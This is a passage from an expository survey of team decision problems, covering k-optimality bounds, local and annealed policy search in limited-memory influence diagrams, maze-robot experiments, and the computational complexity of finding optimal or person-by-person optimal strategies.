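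For a fixed $m$, the number of groups to check grows as the $m$th power of the number of team members, so the test is practical only for small groups.

Bauso and Pesenti demonstrate the test on a team of five with the cost

$$\begin{aligned} J(x) = {} & x_1+x_2-3x_3+x_4+x_5-5x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3 \\ & -4x_1x_4-4x_1x_5-4x_2x_4-4x_2x_5-5x_4x_5. \end{aligned}$$

From "all 0", only member 3 can lower the cost alone. This brings the cost to $-3$, and no other member can then lower it alone. If members update in pairs instead, members 1 and 2 first switch together, which also gives a cost of $-3$. Members 3 and 4 then lower it to $-11$, and members 5 and 1 lower it to $-23$, with everyone choosing 1. The test confirms that this is the best joint choice. For members 1 and 2, for example, the expression above is $2 - 5 + 2 = -1$.

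Pairs are not always enough, even when members never have conflicting reasons to switch. A cost of this form is submodular if no $a_{ij}$ is positive, which means that one member's switch to 1 never makes another's more costly. Bauso and Pesenti give the example

$$J(x) = 2x_1+2x_2+2x_3-3x_1x_2-3x_1x_3-3x_2x_3.$$

"All 0" costs 0. The cost rises to 2 if one member switches and to 1 if two switch, but it falls to $-3$ if all three switch. The local search misses this last solution, even though a central planner could find it quickly for a team of any size by using network-flow methods to minimize such submodular costs.

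Bauso and Pesenti also claim that starting from "all 1" leads to the best joint choice if each member follows a threshold rule, choosing 1 when at least a certain number of others do. This is not true in general. With the cost $2x_1+3x_2-4x_1x_2$, each of two members does best to copy the other. The cost at "both 1" is 1, and either member would raise it by switching alone, but the cost at "both 0" is 0.

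### Bounds on the loss

Researchers on multi-agent systems call a similar property $k$-optimality. They study it in distributed constraint optimization, where each agent chooses one action and the team's reward is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few agents. Underwater vehicles that share an observation task might form such a team, with only nearby vehicles affecting one another's rewards. A choice of actions is $k$-optimal if no group of $k$ or fewer agents can raise the total reward by changing their actions.

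Pearce and Tambe, in *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, gave the first general bounds on how much such a team can lose. Suppose each term depends on two agents and is never negative. If $R(a)$ is the reward of a k-optimal choice and $R(a^*)$ is the highest possible reward, then for $n$ agents and $k<n$,

$$R(a) \ge \frac{k-1}{2n-k-1}\,R(a^*).$$

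The proof averages over groups. Pick $k$ agents at random and let them switch to their actions in $a^*$. For any given pair of agents, there are three possibilities:

- Both switch, with probability $p = \frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)}$, and their term has its value in $a^*$.
- Neither switches, with probability $q = \frac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}$, and their term has its value in $a$.
- Only one switches, and their term is at least zero.

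The average reward after such a switch is therefore at least $pR(a^*) + qR(a)$. This average cannot exceed $R(a)$, because no group of $k$ agents can improve on $a$. Rearranging gives $R(a) \ge \frac{p}{1-q}R(a^*)$, which simplifies to the bound.

For $k=1$, the bound is zero. No better general bound is possible, because in the two-person example "both 0" can have any positive value $\varepsilon$ and still be 1-optimal.

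The guarantee can be stronger if we know which agents interact. Pearce and Tambe derive bounds of $(k-1)/(k+1)$ for a ring, where each agent interacts only with its two neighbors, and $(k-1)/(n-1)$ for a star, where all the others interact only with a central agent. The table shows the guaranteed share of the highest reward for ten agents.

| $k$ | Every pair may interact | Star | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
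| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 22.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| 7 | 50% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 9 | 80% | 88.9% | 80% |

The bound for a ring does not depend on the number of agents, so in a ring of a thousand, checking groups of three still guarantees half of the highest reward.

These worst cases can occur. Suppose each pair among ten agents earns 1 if both choose 1, 1/8 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. "All 0" yields $45/8$, or 5.625, which is one-eighth of the best possible reward. If three agents switch to 1, they earn 3 among themselves and the other seven earn $21/8$, for the same total. No group of three or fewer can raise the total by switching, so "all 0" is 3-optimal. A group of four can raise it to 7.875.

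The bound can be much higher if we know that rewards vary little. Bowring, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*, assume that the smallest reward in each term is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the largest. For terms that depend on two agents, this raises the guarantee from $B$ to $B + \beta(1-B)$. With ten agents, $k=3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the guarantee rises from 12.5 to 56.25 percent. For $k=1$, the guarantee is only $\beta$, which any choice of actions would achieve.

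Pearce and Tambe also calculate how many joint choices a k-optimal choice must equal or beat. If ten agents have two actions each, a 7-optimal choice is at least as good as 94.5 percent of all joint choices, even if every pair of agents may interact. If the ten agents form a ring, a 3-optimal choice is at least as good as 69 percent. Both choices are guaranteed at least half the highest reward, but Pearce and Tambe suggest that a better solution may be easier to find in the ring.

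Negative rewards weaken the guarantee. We can add a constant to each term to make every term non-negative, but the bound then applies to the total including the constants, and the original reward may be a much smaller fraction of the best possible reward.

The bounds also require $k$ to be at least the number of agents in each term of the reward. In the earlier example where only "all 1" and "all 0" earn any reward, the reward is a single term that depends on all $n$ agents, so the bounds give no guarantee for groups smaller than the whole team.

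The agents in these problems observe nothing, but the averaging argument also applies to policies in a static team. If the utility is a sum of non-negative terms for pairs of members, the expected value of each term depends only on those two members' policies. In a dynamic team, another member's policy may affect what the pair observes, so the expected value of their term can depend on that policy too.

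### Searching over k policies in a LIMID

To use any of these guarantees, a team must check whether some group of $k$ can improve its strategy. Maua and Cozman (2016), in *Fast local search methods for solving limited memory influence diagrams*, prove that finding such an improvement in a LIMID is W[1]-hard. Trying all groups takes time that grows roughly as the $k$-th power of the number of decisions. Computer scientists take the hardness result to mean that we are unlikely to find a method whose exponent doesn't increase with $k$.

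Maua and Cozman therefore developed methods that search over groups of $k$ policies approximately. In their experiments, these methods were faster and more accurate than existing local search algorithms. However, an approximate search may miss an improvement, so the strategy it ends with may not be k-stable.

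## How far local optima fall short, and methods that search more widely

This section assumes that teams maximize utility. A team that stops at a person-by-person optimum can lose almost all the utility it could have achieved in the worst case, but the usual loss depends on the problem. A search over one policy at a time missed the best strategy in only one of the 50 pig problems that Hankimaa and colleagues generated. Nilsson and Höhle (2005), in *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information*, studied a harder task, in which a robot with no memory must find its way through a maze.

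### A robot without a memory

The robot starts at random on one of 22 tiles and has ten moves. It earns 1 if it is on a goal tile after the tenth move and 0 otherwise, so expected utility is the probability of ending there. Before each move, four sensors report whether there is a wall to the north, south, east and west. The robot then moves one tile or stays where it is. It knows how many moves it has made but forgets every earlier reading and action.

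With 16 possible readings and five actions, each move has $5^{16}$ deterministic policies, about 153 billion, and the ten moves together have about $10^{112}$ strategies. (The exact solver of Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon has handled random limited-memory diagrams with up to $10^{64}$ strategies.) Nilsson and Höhle therefore had no exact optimum to compare with, except when the equipment was perfect, because the robot can then always reach the goal.

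In the first maze, one strategy that does so starts by going south if possible, east if not, and west if neither is possible. For the next seven moves the robot goes south if it can and east if it can't. It then goes north and finally east, whatever it sees. The last two moves work only because the earlier ones have brought the robot to the right part of the maze, so the ten policies have to fit together.

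Nilsson and Höhle used three mazes with the same walls but different goals. In each they tested perfect and noisy sensors with perfect and noisy motors. A noisy sensor misses a wall 10 percent of the time and 5 percent of the time reports a wall that isn't there. Noisy motors carry out the intended move 89 percent of the time, and when they fail, they usually leave the robot where it was.

### Five hundred runs for each problem

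Nilsson and Höhle ran single policy updating 500 times on each of the twelve problems. Every run started with uniformly random policies and went through the ten decisions in a random order. The table compares these runs with three other methods.

| Maze | Motors | Sensors | Worst of 500 | Average of 500 | Best of 500 | Backward order | Greedy | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | noisy | noisy | 0.816 | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.840 |
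| 1 | noisy | perfect | 0.898 | 0.915 | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.926 |
| 1 | perfect | noisy | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| 1 | perfect | perfect | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | noisy | noisy | 0.275 | 0.604 | 0.684 | 0.653 | 0.625 | 0.678 |
| 2 | noisy | perfect | 0.323 | 0.776 | 0.859 | 0.836 | 0.620 | 0.853 |
| 2 | perfect | noisy | 0.464 | 0.819 | 0.934 | 0.866 | 0.645 | 0.866 |
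| 2 | perfect | perfect | 0.455 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | noisy | noisy | 0.682 | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | noisy | perfect | 0.872 | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| 3 | perfect | noisy | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| 3 | perfect | perfect | 0.909 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mean | | | 0.705 | 0.876 | 0.914 | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.906 |

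In maze 1, the worst run is never more than 0.03 below the best, so it hardly matters where the search stops. The gap can be much larger in maze 2, where one run with perfect equipment ended with a strategy that reaches the goal only 45.5 percent of the time, although another strategy always reaches it. Such bad results were uncommon in that case, since the runs averaged 0.956.

Moving the goal was enough to cause this difference, so the typical loss in one problem is a poor guide to the loss in another, even a very similar one. Random starting policies might also have led the search to other stopping points, since these runs differed only in the order of updating.

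### Backward order and greedy choice

A team that can do only one run has to choose the order in which to improve its policies. Nilsson and Höhle suggest starting with the last decision and working backward. They prove that every soluble diagram has a solution order of this kind. The maze would be soluble if the robot remembered everything.

The backward order did better than the average random order overall, but not reliably. In maze 1 with noisy motors and perfect sensors, it reached 0.899, and 95.6 percent of the random orders did better.

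The greedy method calculates the gain from every possible single update and makes the largest one. It needed 18 updates on average, compared with 43 for the backward order, but it computed all ten possible updates each time and so passed nearly three times as many messages. It also had the lowest mean of the three methods. In maze 2 with perfect motors and noisy sensors, it stopped at 0.645, although a better strategy was worth 0.934. The update with the largest immediate gain can commit the robot to a route that later updates cannot undo.

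### Annealing one policy at a time

Simulated annealing usually means a search that sometimes accepts a worse solution at random, but less and less often as a "temperature" falls. Nilsson and Höhle's version instead updates the policies in backward order and, for the first few cycles, gives the inferior actions some probability too. In cycle $c$, the best action is $xc$ times as likely as each of the others. After $y$ cycles, the inferior actions get no probability, and the method becomes ordinary policy updating.

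With the main setting, $x=6$ and $y=3$, the robot's best action has probability 0.6 in the first cycle, 0.75 in the second and 0.82 in the third. The method computes expected utilities with these probabilities, without sampling actions, so it gives the same result every time.

Nilsson and Höhle introduce the method as taking downhill steps, but they also point out that expected utility never falls. Each update lowers the probability of every inferior action, whichever action is currently best. The method helps because it keeps policies from becoming final too early.

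In the shipyard, updating one policy at a time can stop at 10.8 because of an unused reply. Annealing avoids this. If West updates first, then East, then the supervisor, the supervisor still leaves the equipment in place with probability 1/7 after the first cycle, so West learns to reject a high price when the equipment stays. After East's next update, leaving the equipment in place is worth 9.84 and moving it is worth 9.74. The supervisor therefore switches to leaving it in place, and the team eventually reaches 11.3.

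Annealing does not help two members playing Hi-Lo who both start by choosing Hi with probability 1/4. Each prefers Lo, and every cycle makes Lo more likely.

In the mazes, annealing averaged 0.906 and came within 1 percent of the best of the 500 runs in eleven of the twelve problems. It passed about 50 percent more messages than the backward order. Nilsson and Höhle also tried 21 settings of $x$ and $y$ on the nine problems with imperfect equipment. Their averages ranged from 0.857 to 0.875, and 19 were above the backward order's 0.863. The main setting was the best of the 21 on these mazes, so its lead might be smaller on new problems.

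### Random restarts

The simplest way to search more widely is to run the basic method many times and keep the best result. If a single run beats some target with probability $p$, at least one of $m$ independent runs does so with probability $1-(1-p)^m$.

In maze 2 with perfect motors and noisy sensors, 41 percent of the random orders beat annealing, so six runs would be enough to beat it with 95 percent probability. With noisy motors and perfect sensors, only 5.4 percent did, so the robot's designer would need 54 runs for the same probability. A backward run took about one second, so 54 runs would probably take about a minute. Annealing is a good choice when each run is slow, but on problems of this size restarts can do as well or better.

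### A temperature for the whole problem

Liu and Ihler apply the idea of a temperature to the joint problem. In the dual formula described earlier, they subtract only part of each decision's entropy term:

$$\max_\tau \Big\{ \langle\theta,\tau\rangle + H(x;\tau) - (1-\epsilon)\sum_{i\in D} H(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)};\tau) \Big\}.$$

At temperature $\epsilon = 1$, the subtracted terms vanish and the objective is concave, with a single peak. At $\epsilon = 0$, it is the original objective. Deterministic annealing starts at a high temperature, finds the peak and follows it as the temperature falls. Liu and Ihler prove that if a global optimum of the smoothed problem has deterministic policies, those policies are also globally optimal for the original problem.

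In the two-person example, let $t$ again be the probability of "both 1", with the rest on "both 0". The smoothed objective is

$$-(1-t)\log 2 + (2\epsilon-1)\,h(t), \qquad h(t) = -t\log t-(1-t)\log(1-t).$$

| Temperature $\epsilon$ | Peak at $t$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.970 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

Below 0.5, "both 0" becomes a second local optimum, but the search has already reached "both 1" without anyone choosing a good starting strategy.

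The peak at a high temperature can also lead to the wrong solution, because entropy favors outcomes that the team can reach in many ways. Suppose each member has two versions of action 0, and any combination of them is worth 0.6. "Both 1" is still worth 1, and all other pairs are worth nothing. The probability of "both 1" is 0.29 at $\epsilon=1$ and falls to zero as the temperature approaches 0.5, so the team ends with a value of 0.6.

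### Passing messages and moving together

Liu and Ihler search for these peaks by belief propagation, which passes messages between clusters of variables, much as single policy updating does. The cluster that holds a decision combines its incoming messages into a score for each observation and action, similar to $G_i(y_i,a_i)$. It then gives each action a probability proportional to its score raised to the power $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the temperature. If one action scores twice as high as another, it is twice as likely at temperature 1, four times as likely at 0.5 and 1,024 times as likely at 0.1. The outgoing messages include this policy, so one pass through the clusters can adjust every decision.

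They also propose a proximal method, which penalizes large changes from the current policies. In its simplest form, every member updates at the same time by the rule

$$\delta_i^{\text{new}}(a_i\mid y_i) = \frac{\delta_i(a_i\mid y_i)\,G_i(y_i,a_i)}{\sum_{a'}\delta_i(a'\mid y_i)\,G_i(y_i,a')}.$$

Each member becomes more likely to choose actions that do well with the others' current policies, but doesn't switch to them completely. Liu and Ihler point out that this lets members correct earlier mistakes and make cooperative moves. Expected utility never falls when the computation is exact.

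Suppose the two members choose 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Simultaneous best replies never settle from this start, but under the soft rule both probabilities become 2/3 after one update, then 8/9, then 128/129. A soft update also depends on the updating member's own current probability, which a hard update does not use. From 0.9 and 0.25, hard updates therefore lead to "both 0" if the first member goes first, while soft updates lead to "both 1". But if both members start at 0.25, soft updates also end at "both 0".

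This form can be slow. Liu and Ihler also tried a version that weakens the penalty over time and so takes larger steps.

### What Liu and Ihler guarantee

When the clusters form a tree, the temperature has fallen to zero and the messages no longer change, no change to any single policy can improve the resulting strategy.

Some groups of decisions get a stronger guarantee, that no joint change to the group's policies can improve the strategy. With one cluster chosen as the root of the tree, a group qualifies if whoever makes each of its decisions can see everything that the decision's cluster shares with the next cluster toward the root. If all the decisions qualify as one group, the strategy is globally optimal. Liu and Ihler note that this can be arranged for any problem with perfect recall but usually not otherwise.

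In the shipyard example, we can build the tree so that the supervisor and West qualify as a pair, because West sees the supervisor's decision. A different tree does the same for the supervisor and East. The two managers never qualify as a pair, because neither sees what the other does. In the two-person example, no pair qualifies, so the guarantee does not rule out "both 0".

For large problems, a tree may need enormous clusters. In that case, Liu and Ihler use smaller clusters connected in loops, but the calculations are then approximate and the guarantee no longer holds.

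### Random diagrams and diagnostic networks

Liu and Ihler first compared their methods with single policy updating on random diagrams of 20 nodes, in which every variable had four possible values. They averaged the results over 20 diagrams for each setting. On trees, all their methods found better strategies than single policy updating. On graphs with loops, message passing at zero temperature was occasionally worse, but the annealed and proximal methods were always better on average and often beat even single policy updating with exact calculations. The advantage generally grew with the share of nodes that were decisions.

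In a typical run, single policy updating and the zero-temperature method both got stuck by the second iteration, which suggests that the gain came from softening the policies more than from passing messages.

They then adapted two diagnostic networks of 200 to 300 nodes each by turning randomly chosen nodes into decisions. Only graphs with loops were practical at this size. Their methods again did significantly better on average over ten trials.

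These experiments rank the methods but don't show how close any of them came to the best strategy. Liu and Ihler also did not test whether single policy updating would have caught up if it had spent the same time on restarts, as the maze results suggest it might. A diagram with random numbers and randomly placed decisions may also be easier or harder to solve than one that describes a real team.

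### Sensors that have to agree on a code

The sensor experiments come closer to a real team problem. Nine sensors, some accurate and some noisy, sit on a 3 × 3 grid. Each takes a measurement and estimates the local state of a hidden process. A sensor may also send a one-bit signal to its neighbors downstream, but doing so carries a penalty. The best strategies send signals from accurate sensors to noisy ones but not the other way.

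As with the fusion center earlier, the search can stop at a strategy in which nobody sends signals because nobody uses them. To avoid this, Liu and Ihler started single policy updating and the proximal methods from five random sets of policies, and the other methods from five random sets of messages. Single policy updating still did worst in every case. As the penalty for sending signals increased, all the methods converged to strategies that send none.

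Annealing did relatively poorly because the high temperature at the start erased the effect of the random starting points. Sender and receiver can agree that 1 means one thing and 0 another, or the reverse, and both codes work equally well. At a high temperature there is only one peak, which must treat the two codes alike, so the signal carries no information. Liu and Ihler fixed this by adding a random disturbance to the problem and gradually removing it, so that the search favors one code.

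The methods ranked similarly in a larger network of 30 sensors, where single policy updating did even worse. The policies it found appeared to send too many signals when two accurate sensors were connected to the same noisy one. Liu and Ihler averaged their results over ten random trials for the small network and only five for the large one.

### A comparison from 2026

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared local methods with a global solver on 61 problems. The local methods search for stationary points, which are the person-by-person optimal strategies in teams with a separate policy for each decision. The results apply only loosely to such teams, because many of the problems involve absentmindedness, where the decision maker cannot tell several decisions in the same run apart and so uses one policy for all of them.

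In some of the problems, an agent cannot tell whether it is being tested in a simulation. In others, the agent searches for suitable candidates and has to forget the unsuitable ones. The rest are randomly generated decision trees with payoffs between 0 and 1. Tewolde and colleagues ran each local method from 12 random starts and reported the median result.

Gurobi, a commercial global solver, finished only 28 percent of the problems within the time limit. In every simulation and search problem it finished, the typical run of every local method matched the optimum to two decimal places.

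Random problems were harder. Gurobi ran out of time on the three below, but it had found a better strategy than the typical local run did, so the true shortfall is at least as large as the one in the table.

| Nodes in the tree | Best strategy Gurobi found | Median results of the local methods |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.68 |
| 35,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| 42,000 | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

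The choice of local method mattered too. Gradient descent, which moves all the policies a small step in the direction that raises utility fastest, reached the best value, alone or tied, in 44 percent of the problems. Regret matching did so in 70 percent and usually converged much faster. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy, and it chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals.

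Tewolde and colleagues were surprised that the local methods did so well, because they can construct problems where nearly every start fails. Let $x$ be the probability of choosing one of two actions, and let expected utility be

$$\frac{(x^k-\epsilon)^2}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now just a small positive number. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $k=100$, choosing $x=1$ yields about 98. But utility falls as $x$ rises from 0 to 0.955, so a local search that starts anywhere in that range ends at $x=0$, with a utility of 0.01. Twelve random starts would all fail 58 percent of the time. This example depends on using the same policy up to 200 times in one run.

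## How hard the search is

In the comparison just described, the global solver ran out of time on most problems. Complexity theory helps explain why. It studies how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with the length of a problem's description. For team problems, that growth depends on whether we want the best strategy, one that comes close to it, or any person-by-person optimal strategy.

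The difficulty of the search also depends on how we write the problem down. Suppose 100 members each choose 0 or 1 without observing anything. A full payoff table would have $2^{100}$ entries, and we could find the best strategy by scanning it for the largest one. The search becomes hard when the description is far shorter than the list of strategies. This happens, for example, when the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few members, or when each policy has to cover many observations.

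### Finding the best strategy

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions we can check quickly. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans showed in 1985 that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for static teams with two members, when the problem description lists the probability and cost of every combination of observations and actions. Map coloring provides an example. Either one country or two neighboring countries are drawn at random from a map. If one is drawn, both members see its name. If two are drawn, each member sees a different one. Each member then names one of three colors, and the team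 wins if the colors match for a single country or differ for neighbors. The team can win every time only if three colors are enough to color the whole map with no two neighbors sharing a color, which is NP-hard to decide. For a map of 50 countries, fewer than 2,000 numbers describe the problem, but each member has $3^{50}$ policies, about $7 \times 10^{23}$.

Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the same for two sensors that each send one bit to a fusion center, when the sensors' measurements can be dependent given the hypothesis. If the measurements are independent given the hypothesis, threshold rules are enough, so there are only about $(n+1)^2$ pairs of rules to compare when each sensor has $n$ possible readings.

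The search is also hard when the whole decision tree is written out. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that finding the best strategy is NP-hard for trees only three moves deep, with three actions at each decision and no absentmindedness. The map puzzle has this form, with one move by chance and one by each member.

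Finding the best joint strategy is harder still when a team acts repeatedly. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied two agents who influence a shared process over several steps, each seeing only their own observations. The problem's description lists the probabilities and rewards for a single step, along with the number of steps. In 2002 they showed that finding the best strategy is as hard as any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions we can check in exponential time. Some problems in this class provably have no fast method, so this one has none either. That holds even if every problem whose proposed solutions we can check quickly can also be solved quickly. An agent with two possible observations at each step has 1,023 possible histories over ten steps, and a policy needs an action for each.

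### Hard diagrams with few values

The description of a LIMID consists of its diagram and its tables of probabilities and utilities. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even when no variable has more than three values, the nodes form no loop regardless of the arrows' direction, and message passing needs clusters of at most three variables.

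An earlier version of their paper (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) describes a game with such a diagram. Participants in separate rooms take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one, without knowing how many balls it holds or what the others did. They win if the urn ends up empty. The diagram is a chain in which each state of the urn depends only on the previous state and one decision.

The proof uses a chain of this shape to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, a standard NP-hard problem. The chain starts at $x$, $y$ or $z$ with equal probability, and the team gets 1 if it ends at $z$. Each member holds one number $a_i$ and chooses to guard $x$ or $y$. If the chain is at the guarded value when the member's turn comes, it moves to $z$ with probability $1-2^{-a_i/a}$, where $a$ is half the sum of all the numbers. Otherwise it stays where it is. If the numbers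 of those guarding $x$ and $y$ add up to $S_x$ and $S_y$, expected utility is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\big(2^{-S_x/a} + 2^{-S_y/a}\big).$$

This reaches 2/3 only if the two sums are equal. (In the full proof, the probabilities are rounded.)

Finding the exact optimum can be hard even when it is easy to come close. For the numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the best strategy puts 7 and 8 on one side. If the team starts with 6 and 8 on one side, no member can improve the strategy alone, because moving any one number makes the sums less equal. But the team still gets 0.6663, only slightly less than the best possible 0.6667.

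### Coming close to the best

Even finding a strategy close to the best can be hard. Suppose a condition such as "A or B or not C" is drawn at random from a list, and each letter is assigned to a different team member. The three members whose letters appear must each answer true or false, without knowing which condition was drawn or what the others answer. The team scores 1 if the answers satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise. Each condition fails for only one of the eight possible combinations of answers, so members who toss coins score 7/8 on average. Johan Håstad proved that finding a strategy that does noticeably better is NP-hard, even when some strategy always scores 1.

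In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues use his theorem to show that, for decision trees with utilities between 0 and 1, approximating the best value to within any fixed error below 1/8 is NP-hard. Their proof builds on a 1992 proof by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo.

For LIMIDs whose variables can have many values, Mauá and colleagues rule out even much weaker guarantees. If a diagram has $\theta$ probabilities and utilities, no fast method can guarantee a strategy within a factor of $2^{\theta^\gamma}$ of the best, for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. Their proof combines many copies of a hard problem and makes the team's utility the product of the results. If a strategy achieves 99 percent of the best result in each of 1,000 copies, the product is about 0.004 percent of the best.

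The search is much easier if both the number of values per variable and the size of the clusters stay below fixed limits. For that case, Mauá and colleagues give a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the best utility, in time that grows moderately with the size of the diagram and the precision required. The number-dividing chain meets both conditions, and so does the pig breeder's problem without records, however many months it covers.

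### Discarding partial strategies

A good exact algorithm can quickly solve many cases of some NP-hard problems. Mauá and colleagues developed an exact algorithm for LIMIDs and illustrated it with a fire station that has three units. Each unit sent lowers the team's payoff by 1, and the team gains 3.5 only if all three go. The best strategy is therefore to send all three, for a payoff of 0.5.

Single policy updating does not find this strategy. If the other two units each go with probability 1/2, sending the third brings an expected reward of 0.875, which is less than its cost. The first unit to update therefore stays, and the others then stay too.

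The exact algorithm builds strategies one piece at a time. After considering two units, it has the following partial results, which exclude the third unit's own cost.

| First two units | Utility if the third goes | Utility if the third stays |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 1.5 | −2 |
| One goes | −1 | −1 |
| Neither goes | 0 | 0 |

Sending only one of the first two units is worse than sending neither, whatever the third unit does, so the algorithm discards that option. It keeps the options of sending neither and sending both because each is better for one of the third unit's two choices. When the algorithm then adds the third unit, it finds that sending all three is best. If decisions depend on observations, the algorithm first splits each decision into a separate one for every possible observation.

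In the worst case, the method can't discard any partial strategies, and their number grows exponentially. That did not happen in tests on 1,620 random diagrams, where it never kept more than about a million at once. It solved about 96 percent of the diagrams within 12 hours each, including some with $10^{64}$ strategies. An earlier exact method, which turns the diagram into an integer program, solved 68 percent, none with more than $10^{25}$ strategies. Both methods failed on the diagrams whose decisions could depend on the most information.

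Mauá and colleagues also used the algorithm to measure the errors of single policy updating on random chains like the urn's. Most errors were below 10 percent of the best utility. With ten decisions and 20 values per variable, however, a quarter of the chains had errors of at least 10 percent, and the worst errors in the experiment reached 70 percent. The exact algorithm solved every chain in less than three seconds, so there was little reason to use a local search instead.

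In 2013, Arindam Khaled, Eric Hansen and Changhe Yuan used another exact method, branch-and-bound search, which abandons a partial strategy once an upper bound shows that no completion of it can beat the best strategy found so far.

### Finding any person-by-person optimum

Updating a single policy takes little time if we can compute the values $G_i(y_i,a_i)$ quickly, but the time needed to search over groups of $k$ policies rises steeply with $k$. Even when we update one policy at a time, the number of updates may be enormous. Suppose three members each choose 0 or 1, and the team's utility is as follows.

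| Choices | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Starting from 000, only one member can raise utility at each step, so the team has to go through all five strategies to reach the best one. With eight members, such a path can take 98 steps, and the maximum length grows exponentially with the number of members.

Finding a person-by-person optimal strategy is probably not NP-hard, though. Every finite team has one, and we can usually check a candidate quickly. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) explain in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that a search problem with both properties cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers believe is false.

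Computer scientists use other classes for such problems. One of these, PLS, contains the problems of finding a solution that no small change from a fixed list improves, where each change can be checked quickly. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

The main example for teams is the network coordination game. Each pair of linked members has a small table of shared payoffs, and the team's utility is the sum over all pairs. With 100 members and two actions each, at most 19,800 numbers describe the game, although it has $2^{100}$ deterministic strategies. Its deterministic equilibria are exactly the deterministic person-by-person optimal strategies. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) recounts that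 Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis showed in 2011 that finding such an equilibrium is PLS-complete.

Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar had proved a similar result in 2004 for drivers who each choose the quickest route through a network. Each driver wants to minimize their own travel time, but when one changes route, a single function of all the routes changes by the same amount as that driver's time. An equilibrium is therefore person-by-person optimal for a team that minimizes this function. The problem is described by the road network and its delays, and the number of routes available to each driver may be exponential in the size of that description.

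The hard cases need payoffs with many digits. If every payoff in the 100-member game is a whole number from 0 to 10, total utility is at most 49,500, so the search stops after at most that many strict improvements. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the team ignores gains of $\varepsilon$ or less, it stops after at most $1/\varepsilon$ updates, but it may stop far too early. In the eight-member example, scaled to a maximum of 1, each step gains only about 0.01, so a team that ignored gains below 0.02 would stay at the start with a utility of 0.01.

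### When policies may be random

Allowing randomized policies adds equilibria, including saddle points, so finding one might be easier. In Hi-Lo we can find the saddle by solving $1.5q - 0.5 = 0$. In a larger network game with two actions per member, we could likewise write one linear equation for each member's indifference between the two actions. If every value in the solution were between 0 and 1, the solution would be an equilibrium, though possibly a poor one.

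CLS is the class for local search over continuous quantities, such as following the slope of a smooth function to a stationary point. Every problem in CLS is also in PLS, but PLS probably contains problems that are not in CLS. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in September 2026 that finding an exact equilibrium in a network coordination game, randomized or not, is CLS-complete even when each member has only two actions. Earlier proofs needed payoffs that depended on five members at once. Some standard assumptions in cryptography imply that no fast method exists for CLS-complete problems.

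The hardness proof starts from the problem of finding a stationary point of a quadratic function, which was already known to be CLS-complete. A quadratic can contain squares such as $x^2$, but a team's expected utility cannot, because each term contains a given policy only once. The proof therefore replaces $x^2$ with $xy$, where $y$ is a second copy of $x$. However, the two copies need not agree, and a team always has deterministic equilibria, which may not correspond to any stationary point of the quadratic. The proof handles this by adding team members whose choices act as controls. If any control is random at equilibrium, the copies linked to it agree and give a stationary point. If all the controls are deterministic, they encode the solution of a discrete version of the problem, which also yields a stationary point.

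This result also covers small decision trees. In these trees, chance draws one linked pair, and its two members then act without knowing which pair was drawn. For 100 members, the tree has at most 19,800 endpoints. Finding an equilibrium is therefore CLS-complete even for fully written-out trees three moves deep, with two actions per decision and no absentmindedness. The 2023 proof by Tewolde and colleagues required trees six moves deep.

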